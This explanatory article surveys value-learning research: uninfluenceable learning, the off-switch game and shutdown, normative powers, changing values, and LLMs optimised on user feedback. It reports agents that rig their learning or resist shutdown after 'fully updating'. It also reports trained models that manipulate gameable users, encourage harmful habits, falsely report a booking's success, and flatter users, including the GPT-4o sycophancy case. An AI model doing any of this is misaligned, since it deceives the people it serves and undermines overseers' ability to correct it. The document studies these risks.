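The word "if" in the third instruction needs a causal reading, in which the agent imagines the world as it is with one thing changed. On an evidential reading, the agent would consider the cases in which it learns that the condition is true. A discussion in the comments on *the best value indifference method so far*, a post on making agents indifferent to changes in their values, ended in agreement that the causal version is uninfluenceable and the evidential one isn't. Suppose the robot must deliver the parcel wherever its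 owner would say if nobody interrupted him. It could arrange for a colleague to interrupt whenever he was about to say "office". He would then say "home" in every uninterrupted case, so on the evidential reading the robot has rigged the answer. On the causal reading, the robot has to imagine the same situation without the interruption, and the owner is as likely to say "office" as before.

Designers could try to avoid the question by making the condition a real but very unlikely event, such as a random process that on rare occasions prevents the agent from starting up. The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), warned that supposing a very unlikely event can lead to strange beliefs. An agent that supposed it hadn't started up, despite all the evidence that it had, might conclude that its senses were wrong.

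### Learning directly from the user

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021) describes two designs of this kind. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function its user intends and treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about that function. In the counterfactual design, the agent maximises the reward function its user would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

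The running example is a gridworld in which the user wants diamonds but the agent starts with a reward function that rewards rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, or step on tiles that change its reward function. A standard agent sets its function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A direct learner that trusts the user goes to him as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds. If a counterfactual agent's safe policy is to visit the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have changed its function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

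The paper shows that under certain assumptions, the only reason either agent has to influence its user's feedback is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the feedback affects the world only through the agent. If the same message also went to a shop that ordered goods, the agent might want to change the message to influence what the shop ordered. Another assumption is that the feedback reveals nothing else useful, such as where the diamonds are.

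The two designs have different weaknesses. The direct learner never observes the function its user intends, so it can't learn from experience how his words relate to that function, and the designers have to specify the relationship. They might assume that he acts more or less rationally to get what he wants, but this won't hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how its user responds to events, but it has to assume that he would have responded the same way under the safe policy.

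Both agents may also have a strong enough incentive to get information that they force it out of the user, like the robot that locks its owner in the lift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares the counterfactual design with a simpler one, in which the agent learns a model of a person's preferences and its designers then freeze that model. Once the model is frozen, the agent gains nothing by interrogating anyone, but it also can't learn from anything the person says later.

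### Choosing the default and defining the terms

Like the algebraic repair, the construction works for any default policy and gives designers no basis for choosing one. If the parents would disagree, the child's career depends on which of them the agent would ask under the default policy. If the default is to ask neither, every environment gives an even mixture of the two functions, so the process is uninfluenceable but the agent has nothing to learn. In the gridworld, it would always take the money, even if both parents would have said "doctor".

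Doing nothing is therefore a sensible default only if people would record their wishes anyway, as in the envelope example. Another possible default is a policy devoted entirely to learning. Such a policy might be dangerous to carry out, but the agent only has to predict what it would have found. The agent could still do harm while making the prediction.

It may also be hard to know what would have happened. An hour after someone turns the agent on, the contents of the envelope are probably easy to guess. After ten years in which the agent has reorganised its owner's working life, what she would have written without it is much less clear. In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter distinguished narrow values, such as whether a person is having a nice time, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. The reply was that learning narrow values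 gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while learning ambitious ones depends heavily on the details. Whether a man wants his parcel at home probably doesn't depend on which harmless default the designers choose. What he would want for the distant future might. (Values that people change over time raise further problems.)

The designers must also define the terms of the instruction. If the rule is "do what a parent would say when asked", the agent needs definitions of "parent" and "asking" that pick out the right things in the world. A definition based on sound would count a recording of the mother's voice as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues note that fully defining many uninfluenceable functions could require solving the symbol grounding problem (how symbols get their meaning), which they don't address. Other proposals face this difficulty too, but theirs makes mistakes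 harder to fix later.

### Correcting the agent later

People are unlikely to specify an agent's values correctly on the first attempt. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of owners who want to maximise human happiness and start by rewarding an agent for the number of smiling people. After the agent finds a loophole, they change the reward function so that it doesn't count people on drugs that make them smile. The paper describes an agent with an input terminal that lets its owners make such changes while it runs.

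If these changes determine which function is correct, the process is almost certainly riggable. The owners decide what to change partly by watching the agent, and the agent controls what they see. It might hide one loophole, or reveal another that it expects them to close in a way that suits it. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers must treat each change as evidence about a fact that is already settled. They must also specify in advance what each change would be evidence of, including changes they haven't thought of yet.

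An agent built this way can have good reason, by its own standards, to ignore its owners. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a direct learner won't learn from an update that it judges uninformative, and may misjudge this if the designers have misdescribed the user's behaviour. A counterfactual agent may ignore an update that its user would not have made under the safe policy, and such updates could include many of the most important ones. Suppose the garden robot mows down some seedlings and its owner tells it to spare them. If its safe policy was to stay in the shed, she would never have seen the problem or given that instruction, so the robot may ignore it.

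### An agent that thinks it knows the answer

Some researchers have hoped that uncertainty about values would itself make an agent accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot is designed to maximise a person's utility function but is uncertain what that function is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off, and it treats her decision as evidence about the function.

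Suppose the robot's plan is worth 10 points if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the plan is good with probability $p$, and that the person judges wrongly with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $20p-10$, and letting her decide is worth $10p-10e$. The robot therefore prefers to let her decide, rather than act at once, whenever

$$e<1-p$$

A robot that is 60% sure of its plan will defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. More generally, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the person's. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists an overconfident agent and an irrational person as conditions under which the result degrades.

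An uninfluenceable agent learns about a fixed fact, so it generally expects to become surer as evidence accumulates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued, in *updated deference*, that this undermines the case for deference. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that its programmers know which. It begins to pursue the first, and the programmers run for the off switch. The agent infers that the first function is wrong, but can't tell which of the other two is right. If it picks one, it will score 100 if that function is correct and 0 if it isn't, so its expected score is 50. If people left to themselves would score 70 on the correct function, the agent does better by letting them switch it off.

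But the agent can do even better by staying on, finding out from the programmers which function is correct, and then pursuing it for nearly 100 points. It has then "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. The objection applies even if the agent never becomes certain, because an agent that can't resolve its remaining uncertainty will average over it and then behave as if it had a single fixed utility function.

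Making the agent believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help. It would defer to people only because it thinks their behaviour tracks the correct function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If their behaviour suited every remaining candidate function equally well, the agent could probably find something that suited all of them even better.

If $\eta$ picks out the right values, this outcome may be acceptable, since the people involved would have little reason to switch the agent off. If $\eta$ contains a mistake, the agent will learn the wrong function and treat its designers' protests as evidence it has already taken into account. Making the agent uninfluenceable stops it from manipulating the values it learns, but also stops its designers from correcting them.

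Stuart Russell, who helped to develop the off-switch game, replied in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that an agent could become certain of a very bad function only if its designers had given the right one a prior probability of zero. Even then, they might have included one close enough that maximising it would secure 99.9% of the available value, probably far more than people could achieve unaided. He added that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself a plan, and that the agent should let people veto it unless it is certain what they would decide. If the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem.

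Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that by then, any rule anyone now knows how to state would have led the agent to a function far from what people want. The article's author thought the disagreement depended on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Russell's point about priors is sound, but it covers only mistakes about which candidates to include. A mistake in the rule that connects people's words to their values could mislead an agent even if the right function was among its initial candidates.

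*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a later reply, argues that a person's request that an agent shut down is a credible signal about what will happen if it doesn't. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades her orders. This seems right for an agent whose learned utility function gives weight to such requests, but the agent in Yudkowsky's argument may have learned one that doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent that learns values by working with a person will shut down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent knows the relevant facts about her values, it can control whether it shuts down, it knows what she has observed, and she never asks it to shut down unnecessarily. Designers are least able to guarantee the first condition.

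*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise. The agent would plan ahead using an uninfluenceable learning process, but would choose each action as if that process were never going to change. It would therefore have no reason to stop its user from changing the process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returned the reward function he had most recently supplied. The agent's final reward function could still depend on its past behavior, so the arrangement as a whole would be riggable, although the agent would not plan to exploit this. The agent would also have no reason to protect its learning process from accidents.

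## When asking or acting changes what is right or wanted

An uninfluenceable agent requires some fact about values that its actions don't change. Many ordinary moral facts don't meet this condition. A robot does wrong if it takes a ladder from a neighbour's shed, unless the neighbour has just said yes. If the robot's owner promises to return the ladder by noon, he acquires a duty to do so. Once a soldier hears an order, disobeying it may be wrong, even if the same act was innocent before.

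Commenters on Armstrong's cookie example raised the case of orders. One observed that in moral systems based on the authority of parents, religions, courts or employers, ignoring a ruling is an offence in itself, whether or not the act would otherwise have been wrong. Such systems also tend to treat openly defying a ruling differently from acting on a suspicion of what it would be. If so, the child who takes the cookie without asking may have understood its parents' morality correctly, since taking it after being refused would add the offence of disobedience.

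### Powers to create duties and permissions

In philosophy, a normative power is the ability to change duties or permissions by saying so. Gary Watson's *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010) describes normative powers as "powers to create or rescind practical requirements at will".

Not every act that changes someone's duties exercises such a power. Murphy (2025) explains in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise* that a person changes her legal position by moving house or assaulting someone, but doesn't exercise a legal power by doing either. The philosopher Joseph Raz reserved the term for acts that people would normally perform only to bring about the change, such as signing a will. Chang (2020) adds in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the act refers to itself. Someone who promises to wash a car intends that very promise to give her a reason to wash it.

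Requests seem to work similarly. In an example from David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons*, someone has written a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it until he asks you to, but his request gives you one.

Enoch compares this with two less puzzling ways of giving a reason, both described in Brian Bix's 2012 review for Jotwell. A friend may remind you of a reason you already had, such as the need to set your child an example. Or a change in the facts may trigger a standing reason, as when a price rise gives you a reason to buy less. Enoch concludes that requests and commands are a special kind of trigger, although they seem to do more than either. You already had a reason to help friends with small tasks if they asked, and your friend asked. The case is special because your friend intends to give you a reason and you respond to that intention.

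### Conserving basic values but not permissions

If Enoch is right, a designer can answer the objection from consent and promises by applying conservation to basic values, such as "respect refusals", rather than to the permissions and duties that follow from them.

Suppose a robot has to clear its owner's gutters. The job scores 10 if the robot borrows the neighbour's ladder with permission, 4 if it works without the ladder, and −20 if it takes the ladder without permission. The robot is certain that this utility function is correct, and thinks the neighbour would agree to lend the ladder with probability 0.6. Asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is more than 4, so the robot asks. Asking raises the probability that it will have permission to borrow the ladder from 0 to 0.6, but its credence in the utility function stays at 1. Conservation of expected ethics therefore holds,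 although the permission depends on what the robot does.

Conserving the permission as well would make the robot behave worse. Its designers would have to tie the permission to something that asking can't change, such as whether the neighbour would agree if asked. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that she would. Borrowing the ladder without asking is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and asking first is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. If waiting for her to come home lowers the value of asking by more than 1.2 points, the robot takes the ladder without asking. Predicting her answer is a good way to learn what she wants, but it doesn't give the robot her permission.

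The reply also has some philosophical support. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, describes two ways a promise might create a duty. The promise might meet the condition of a standing norm, "if you have promised something, do it", or it might constitute the new duty directly. He finds the standing norm more plausible in the usual cases. Pruss (2024), in *Do we have normative powers?*, argues that someone who only triggers a standing norm isn't exercising a normative power. If a man promises to send his neighbour a dollar on any day her dog barks, the dog can put him under an obligation by barking, even though dogs don't have normative powers.

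Chang thinks standing principles don't fully account for promises. If a boulder falls into the road, a driver has a reason to swerve, and if a man punches someone, he has a reason to make amends. A promise that merely triggers a principle gives reasons in the same way, so the principle can't explain why the reasons we create by promising seem distinctively up to us. A designer may not need to explain that, because the robot has to keep its promises whatever makes them binding.

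The designer should worry that anything fits the conditional form so easily. The child who will follow whichever career the last parent recommends could treat "do what the last parent says" as its one basic value. Its credence in that value never changes, however carefully it chooses which parent to ask, so conservation forbids nothing. A reader of Pruss's 2024 post similarly complained that "If you create a norm, treat it as a norm" is also a conditional, but presupposes the power to create norms, which conditionals were supposed to replace.

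The designers therefore have to say which conditionals may count as basic, and the cookie example shows why that takes judgement. The child counts taking a cookie as wrong only after a refusal, which is one way of respecting refusals. Its mistake, if it makes one, is to take silence as a yes, which gives it a reason not to ask. The robot has a reason to ask about the neighbour's ladder, because silence there means no. Sometimes silence does mean yes, as when people walk across an open field until the owner objects. Sometimes the person in charge prefers to leave it unclear. The commenter who raised the case of orders described an employer who pays his staff by sales and would forbid any unscrupulous method he was asked about, but who doesn't inquire too closely into how they sell.

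### What the reply gives up

Moving consent into the utility function also removes a protection. The constraint stopped the delivery robot from pressing its owner to say "home" because his answer was evidence about which utility function was correct. The neighbour's answer is instead an event that the robot's utility function scores. If the robot could badger her until she was certain to agree, its expected score would rise from 7.6 to 10 without changing its credence in its utility function, so conservation of expected ethics permits the badgering.

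Designers must therefore define valid consent in the function itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Murphy quotes, held that promises bind only if the people making them are sane, understand their position and are free from various sorts of pressure. Raz's 1986 definition of consent, which *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* reproduces, focuses on the beliefs of the person consenting. She must believe that her behaviour will change someone else's normative situation, that it will do so because she believes this, and that observers will understand it that way. A visitor who walks past a notice of a park's rules is usually there to enjoy the park, not to take on obligations. A robot that counted her entry as agreement would be relying on consent she never gave. If designers leave out any of these conditions, the robot can get agreement more easily by ignoring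 that condition.

Designers may also be unable to list every power in advance. Pruss thinks it plausible that people can invent new ones. A general might introduce a "slight command", which it would be only slightly wrong to disobey. Someone who says "if you are going to kill me, kill me quickly" gives the murderer a reason to be quick without giving him permission to kill. Pruss thinks such cases support, but don't prove, the view that we create norms instead of only triggering them. Either way, a utility function won't cover a kind of request that people invent after it is written, unless it has a general clause about respecting new practices.

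Murphy thinks that such powers come from social practices. Raz held that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy objects that this infers what is true from what would be good if it were true. In his example, two farmers, Kurt and Bert, agree one Sunday to swap a day's work, with Kurt going first. That evening, Kurt learns that his nephew can help him after all, and calls the deal off. Bert is no worse off than he was that morning. Murphy sees no sense in which binding Kurt is desirable for both farmers, if we consider only the two of them. The case for binding him rests on the benefits of a general practice of keeping promises, and Murphy says that philosophers who appeal to those benefits are reasoning like legislators.

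An agent's designers legislate for it. If it would be useful for consent to change what the agent may do, that is a good reason to build the agent so that consent has this power, whoever is right about where the power comes from. But if Murphy is right, the agent also has to learn which practices are in force around it, and an agent that dealt with enough people might be able to change those practices.

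Orders add another difficulty, because not everyone who gives them has the right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a state that has authority from one that people generally obey, many of them because they believe it has authority. A robot that learned whom to obey by watching whom people obey would not learn who has the right to give orders.

### A model of people whose values change

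A neighbour who lends her ladder wants much the same things afterwards. In other cases the interaction changes what the person wants, and then it's less clear what the agent should be learning. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

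$S$ is the set of world states and $A$ is the set of actions. The person's cognitive state $\theta \in \Theta$ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. Her reward function in that state, $R_\theta$, scores a single step, so the score of a whole history is a sum over steps. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and her next cognitive state, so the system's action can change how she scores later steps.

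The model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist on the next turn, and if it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. Bob's ordinary reward function gives −100 for being shown the theories, and his reward function as a conspiracy theorist gives 100. No policy is best by both, because never showing him the theories is best by the first and always showing them is best by the second.

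Suppose doing nothing scores 0 both before and after Bob is converted. If each turn counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for ten turns is worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, over a long enough run, the best policy always changes a person permanently if doing so would make their average score higher than any the system could achieve without the change.

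They compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. The table shows what each would lead the system to do to Bob over ten turns if, as before, doing nothing scores 0.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | If Bob starts as his ordinary self | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is on each turn | Always shows them | Always shows them |
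| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Always shows them | Always shows them |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Never shows them | Always shows them |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Never shows them | Shows them once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob on each turn, but the system may not alter how he changes | Never shows them | Never shows them |
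| Myopic reward | Bob on the current turn, ignoring later ones | Never shows them | Always shows them |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Never shows them | Never shows them |

The constrained objective and ParetoUD give a good result here only because doing nothing gives a good result. Carroll and colleagues warn that both may be so cautious that they allow only inaction. They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can reverse our intuitions. Suppose the system instead takes Bob to choir practice, where he hates the first evening, loves the later ones, and loses interest if he stops going. The model is the same, but the objectives that led to his ruin before now lead him to a hobby, while the cautious ones keep him at home.

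All this assumes that the system already knows every reward function and how its actions will change Bob. A value-learning agent is uncertain about these and can reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, but more evidence about Bob wouldn't settle which version of him to serve.

### Why "without the system" isn't a neutral baseline

Three of the objectives use as a baseline either how the person would have changed or how well things would have gone if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call the first baseline the natural reward evolution. They define it as the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states under a policy of inaction, and a policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. Their constrained objective resembles conservation of expected ethics but is stricter in one way, because it fixes the probability of every path Bob's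 values might take and not just an expected end point.

This baseline resembles the default policies that make a learning process uninfluenceable, and it has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. If a lonely man writes to an assistant every evening, the assistant will affect him even if it stops answering. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue for extra caution about the influence of systems for which it is especially hard to define.

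Calling what happens without the system "natural" can also be misleading. Suppose Bob's brother sends him conspiracy videos, and without the system Bob has a 0.4 chance of believing them by the end of the year. If the system answered his factual questions honestly, that chance would fall to 0.1. The constrained objective forbids this reduction because it requires the system to leave the chance at 0.4. This preserves the brother's influence, even though he may have been manipulating Bob. The same applies to the influence of advertisers and of other AI systems that Bob would have used instead.

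The baseline also rules out the kind of improvement people seek when they pay tutors and therapists to change how they would otherwise develop. Judging by the values someone would naturally have had can still lead to harmful influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it and would hate the life if he did. Left alone, he keeps the ambition, so a system that judges by his natural values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

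ParetoUD permits influence that departs from the natural evolution, but only if every reward function the person could have scores the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for any of those reward functions without making it worse for another. This is a reasonable way to avoid deciding which self matters, but it still uses inaction as the baseline and gives every reachable self a veto, including selves that only a manipulator would produce. In the choir story, the Bob who has never sung can veto the influence that would lead him to discover that he enjoys it.

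So designers who use a baseline still have to judge which influences are acceptable. Whether conservation is the right requirement depends on what moral evidence is evidence of.

### Values as facts to discover

People often talk about their values as things they discover. A woman who was sure at sixteen that fame was the highest goal in life may later say she was wrong about what she wanted. One defender of this view argues that our minds treat feelings as evidence about our values and discount them when something else explains them. A man disgusted by a dish of ant larvae may attribute his disgust to a general aversion to insects and conclude that it is weak evidence about what he values.

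On this view, answers, choices and feelings are moral evidence. An agent can corrupt this evidence or change which of it it observes, but it can't change the moral fact the evidence is about. Conservation of expected evidence then follows from the ordinary theorem as long as the agent updates properly, and an agent that expects to move its conclusion in a particular direction has made a mistake about evidence.

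Some kinds of reflection fit well with conservation of expected evidence. London and Mohseni model reflection as making a commitment the agent already endorses more precise. In their example, an arborist discovers that she mainly wants an orange for its seeds. Reflection can change the agent's probabilities in their model, but the agent can't expect a change in any particular direction beforehand. They distinguish this from "transformative" experiences, which alter a person's values more deeply.

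Those deeper changes are harder to describe as discoveries. If the man tries the ant larvae and likes them, he has learned what they taste like, but it's odd to say that he valued them all along. Critics compare growing up to wine maturing in a barrel, where the wine becomes something it wasn't before. Reasoning by the rules of evidence also doesn't guarantee that there is a fact to find. The defender himself gives the example of a program built to believe that it lives inside a simple simulated world, when its input comes from a webcam. It would update its beliefs correctly, but they would be about objects that don't exist. A value-learning agent could likewise satisfy conservation while learning about a set of fixed values that its owner doesn't have.

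### Values as what good deliberation would endorse

Other researchers take a person's values to be what she would endorse after thinking well about them. The best-known version in AI research is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) starts from the reflection people actually do. It calls for ways to capture how values might change through growth, reflection and deliberation, so that AI systems and institutions can respond to "our evolving understanding of what is in our best interest".

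On this view, moral evidence is what people conclude under good conditions, together with what they regard as good conditions. An agent can easily change how someone actually deliberates, but not what she would have concluded by deliberating well, if there is one such conclusion, so conservation of expected evidence applies to that conclusion. Her actual deliberation is still the best evidence available, and the agent's designers have a strong reason to protect it from the agent.

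*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models (LLMs), had to draw this line in practice. Its criteria for distorted value judgements exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on what the AI says, integrates it thoughtfully, and feels that her view authentically represents her values, even if it has changed. They also exclude cases in which the AI helps her articulate values she already held. This is a sensible way to sort conversations, but the feeling of authenticity is weak evidence of genuine learning by itself, since Bob the conspiracy theorist presumably has it too. The criteria therefore have to rely mainly on how she reached the view.

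Protecting deliberation may be difficult even if nobody is trying to influence it. In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with an LLM that acted as a thinking partner. The LLM named no values and argued for no side, but people's priorities still shifted towards a personal focus, about as much as in studies that deliberately try to change values. The shift was strongest right after the conversation and had receded by the next task.

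If a system that uses an LLM to ask people about their values knows which way a conversation shifts those values, it can choose to ask immediately or later, depending on the answer it prefers. Conservation of expected evidence is meant to detect this kind of biased question. Designers could have the system wait and ask again, which should help if the shift is temporary but not if it lasts.

The position has a deeper difficulty if good deliberation can lead to more than one conclusion. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sell her father's farm. If she goes through the accounts first and then walks the fields, she will decide to sell with probability 0.7. In the other order, the probability is 0.4. Neither order is deceptive or careless, so there may be no single answer that good deliberation would give. An agent that arranges her week can change the probability that she decides to sell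 by 0.3 through its choice of order. Its designers could make the process uninfluenceable by averaging over the two orders, but they would be choosing the weights for her.

### Values made partly through interaction

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. It concludes that such systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes conflicts with conservation of expected evidence.

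Suppose a student asks her robot for a lift to a hospice where she is thinking of volunteering. The robot expects her to put service above income a year from now with probability 0.7 if she goes and 0.3 if she doesn't. If the correct utility function is the one she will hold then, the robot's decision about the lift changes what it expects to conclude, so the learning process is riggable. The designers could remove the riggability by making the robot's expected credence the same whether or not she goes. But if they set it at 0.3, the robot would have to discount much of what she learned at the hospice and keep planning around her earlier values. Under Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective, the robot would refuse the lift. Either way, it would obstruct ordinary moral growth that the student chose for herself.

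On this view, moral evidence includes the commitments people make and the ways they change, and these partly create the values they are evidence of, much as a promise creates a duty. The agent can affect these commitments and changes, and in teaching or therapy that is its purpose. Holders of the view still consider some influence unacceptable, but they replace the ban on predictable shifts with a test of how the shift comes about. One proposed test is how far the person determined the change herself. The student clearly meets it and Bob probably doesn't. The test is harder to apply to someone who signs a contract binding her future self, knowing that this self will object, because she determined the arrangement but the self who has to live under it wants something else.

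A designer might try to combine this view with conservation by using the approach that worked for the ladder. The student's values could change, while the agent's credences about which kinds of change are legitimate would satisfy the constraint. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent a standard of legitimacy, because its reward functions score what happens to a person but not her change from one reward function to another. They suggest extending the model to do so.

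People's standards for legitimate change can change too. A student who has relied on the robot for years may come to think that any change it brings about in her is a good one. If the robot accepts her new standard, it has an incentive to earn that trust and then use it. If it keeps to the standard she held at the start, its designers have chosen which of her standards counts, and she may have had good reasons for changing it.

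## Whether trained AI systems steer the feedback they learn from

The agents considered so far start with a list of candidate utility functions and a credence in each. Developers don't build large language models this way. A model may write that a user probably wants the cheaper flight, but its design contains no such list.

The usual training method also gives a language model less opportunity to steer its feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The comparisons are complete by that stage, so the language model cannot change them. It can still find answers that the reward model, or the people who made the comparisons, wrongly rate highly.

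Training on live user feedback comes closer to the theory. Users rate the current model's answers, and their ratings shape the next version. The model talks to the people who rate it, so its behavior can affect their ratings. It doesn't need to foresee this effect, because training reinforces whatever earned high ratings, much as the gridworld agents learned by trial and error to avoid their parents.

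Developers treat a thumbs-up as evidence about how the model should behave, so it counts as moral evidence in this setting. A model that finds conduct users would overrate anyway exploits an error in the feedback. Conservation of expected ethics instead concerns conduct that predictably changes the evidence itself.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with standard safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples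 instead of paired comparisons, and repeated the process with the updated model.

| Setting | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful habit the user wants to indulge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
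| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political settings, the feedback is wrong because users already tend to reward agreement, and the model learns this tendency in training. In the booking case, the model changes what the user believes, and her rating depends on that belief. Suppose she would give a thumbs-up to an honest report of failure 10% of the time and to a false report of success 80% of the time. An agent that took her rating as evidence of how well it had served her could expect more favorable evidence if it lied, although she has no ticket in either case. Everitt and Hutter's restriction would forbid the lie, provided the agent's credences implied a low score for a missing ticket.

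In the advice setting, the model influences the judge more directly. It gets the user to take a harmful action, and her experience of taking it raises her later ratings. This comes closest to an agent shifting its expected evidence about values, but it happens only because the researchers stipulated that users who take the action have a good time, which they call unrealistic.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning harmful conduct could win their approval, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with the rest. In the main version, background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

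The model also learned to target gameable users from less obvious clues. In one follow-up, half the users were gameable and could be identified only by their favourite colour, and the model learned to target them faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another, all users opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

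### Feedback gaming and feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* had used "feedback tampering" to mean manipulating users into giving feedback that raises an agent's reward but not their utility. More generally, it distinguished exploiting a flaw in the process that computes reward from modifying that process. Williams and colleagues called their models' behaviour "feedback gaming" because they thought the models were mostly exploiting flaws in how users give ratings. They thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing the user's preferences or values. They acknowledged that the mathematics permits either description, as it does for some examples in the 2024 model of changing values.

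The constraint applies whether or not a system changes the user's preferences. Falsely reporting a booking counts as gaming because it leaves those preferences unchanged, but it still predictably shifts the evidence.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. Having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

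Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the test scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the advice.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes proposed deceiving her for her own good. This may be evidence of deliberate manipulation, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers don't draw a firm conclusion about intent.

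The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. It shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation if some users reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users reward manipulation.

### Approval from real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

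OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had relied partly on the same kind of evidence when deciding whether to release the update. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. If people reward flattery, asking them whether they like a model won't reveal that it flatters them.

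This case looks like exploitation of errors in feedback. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model changed what users would reward, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

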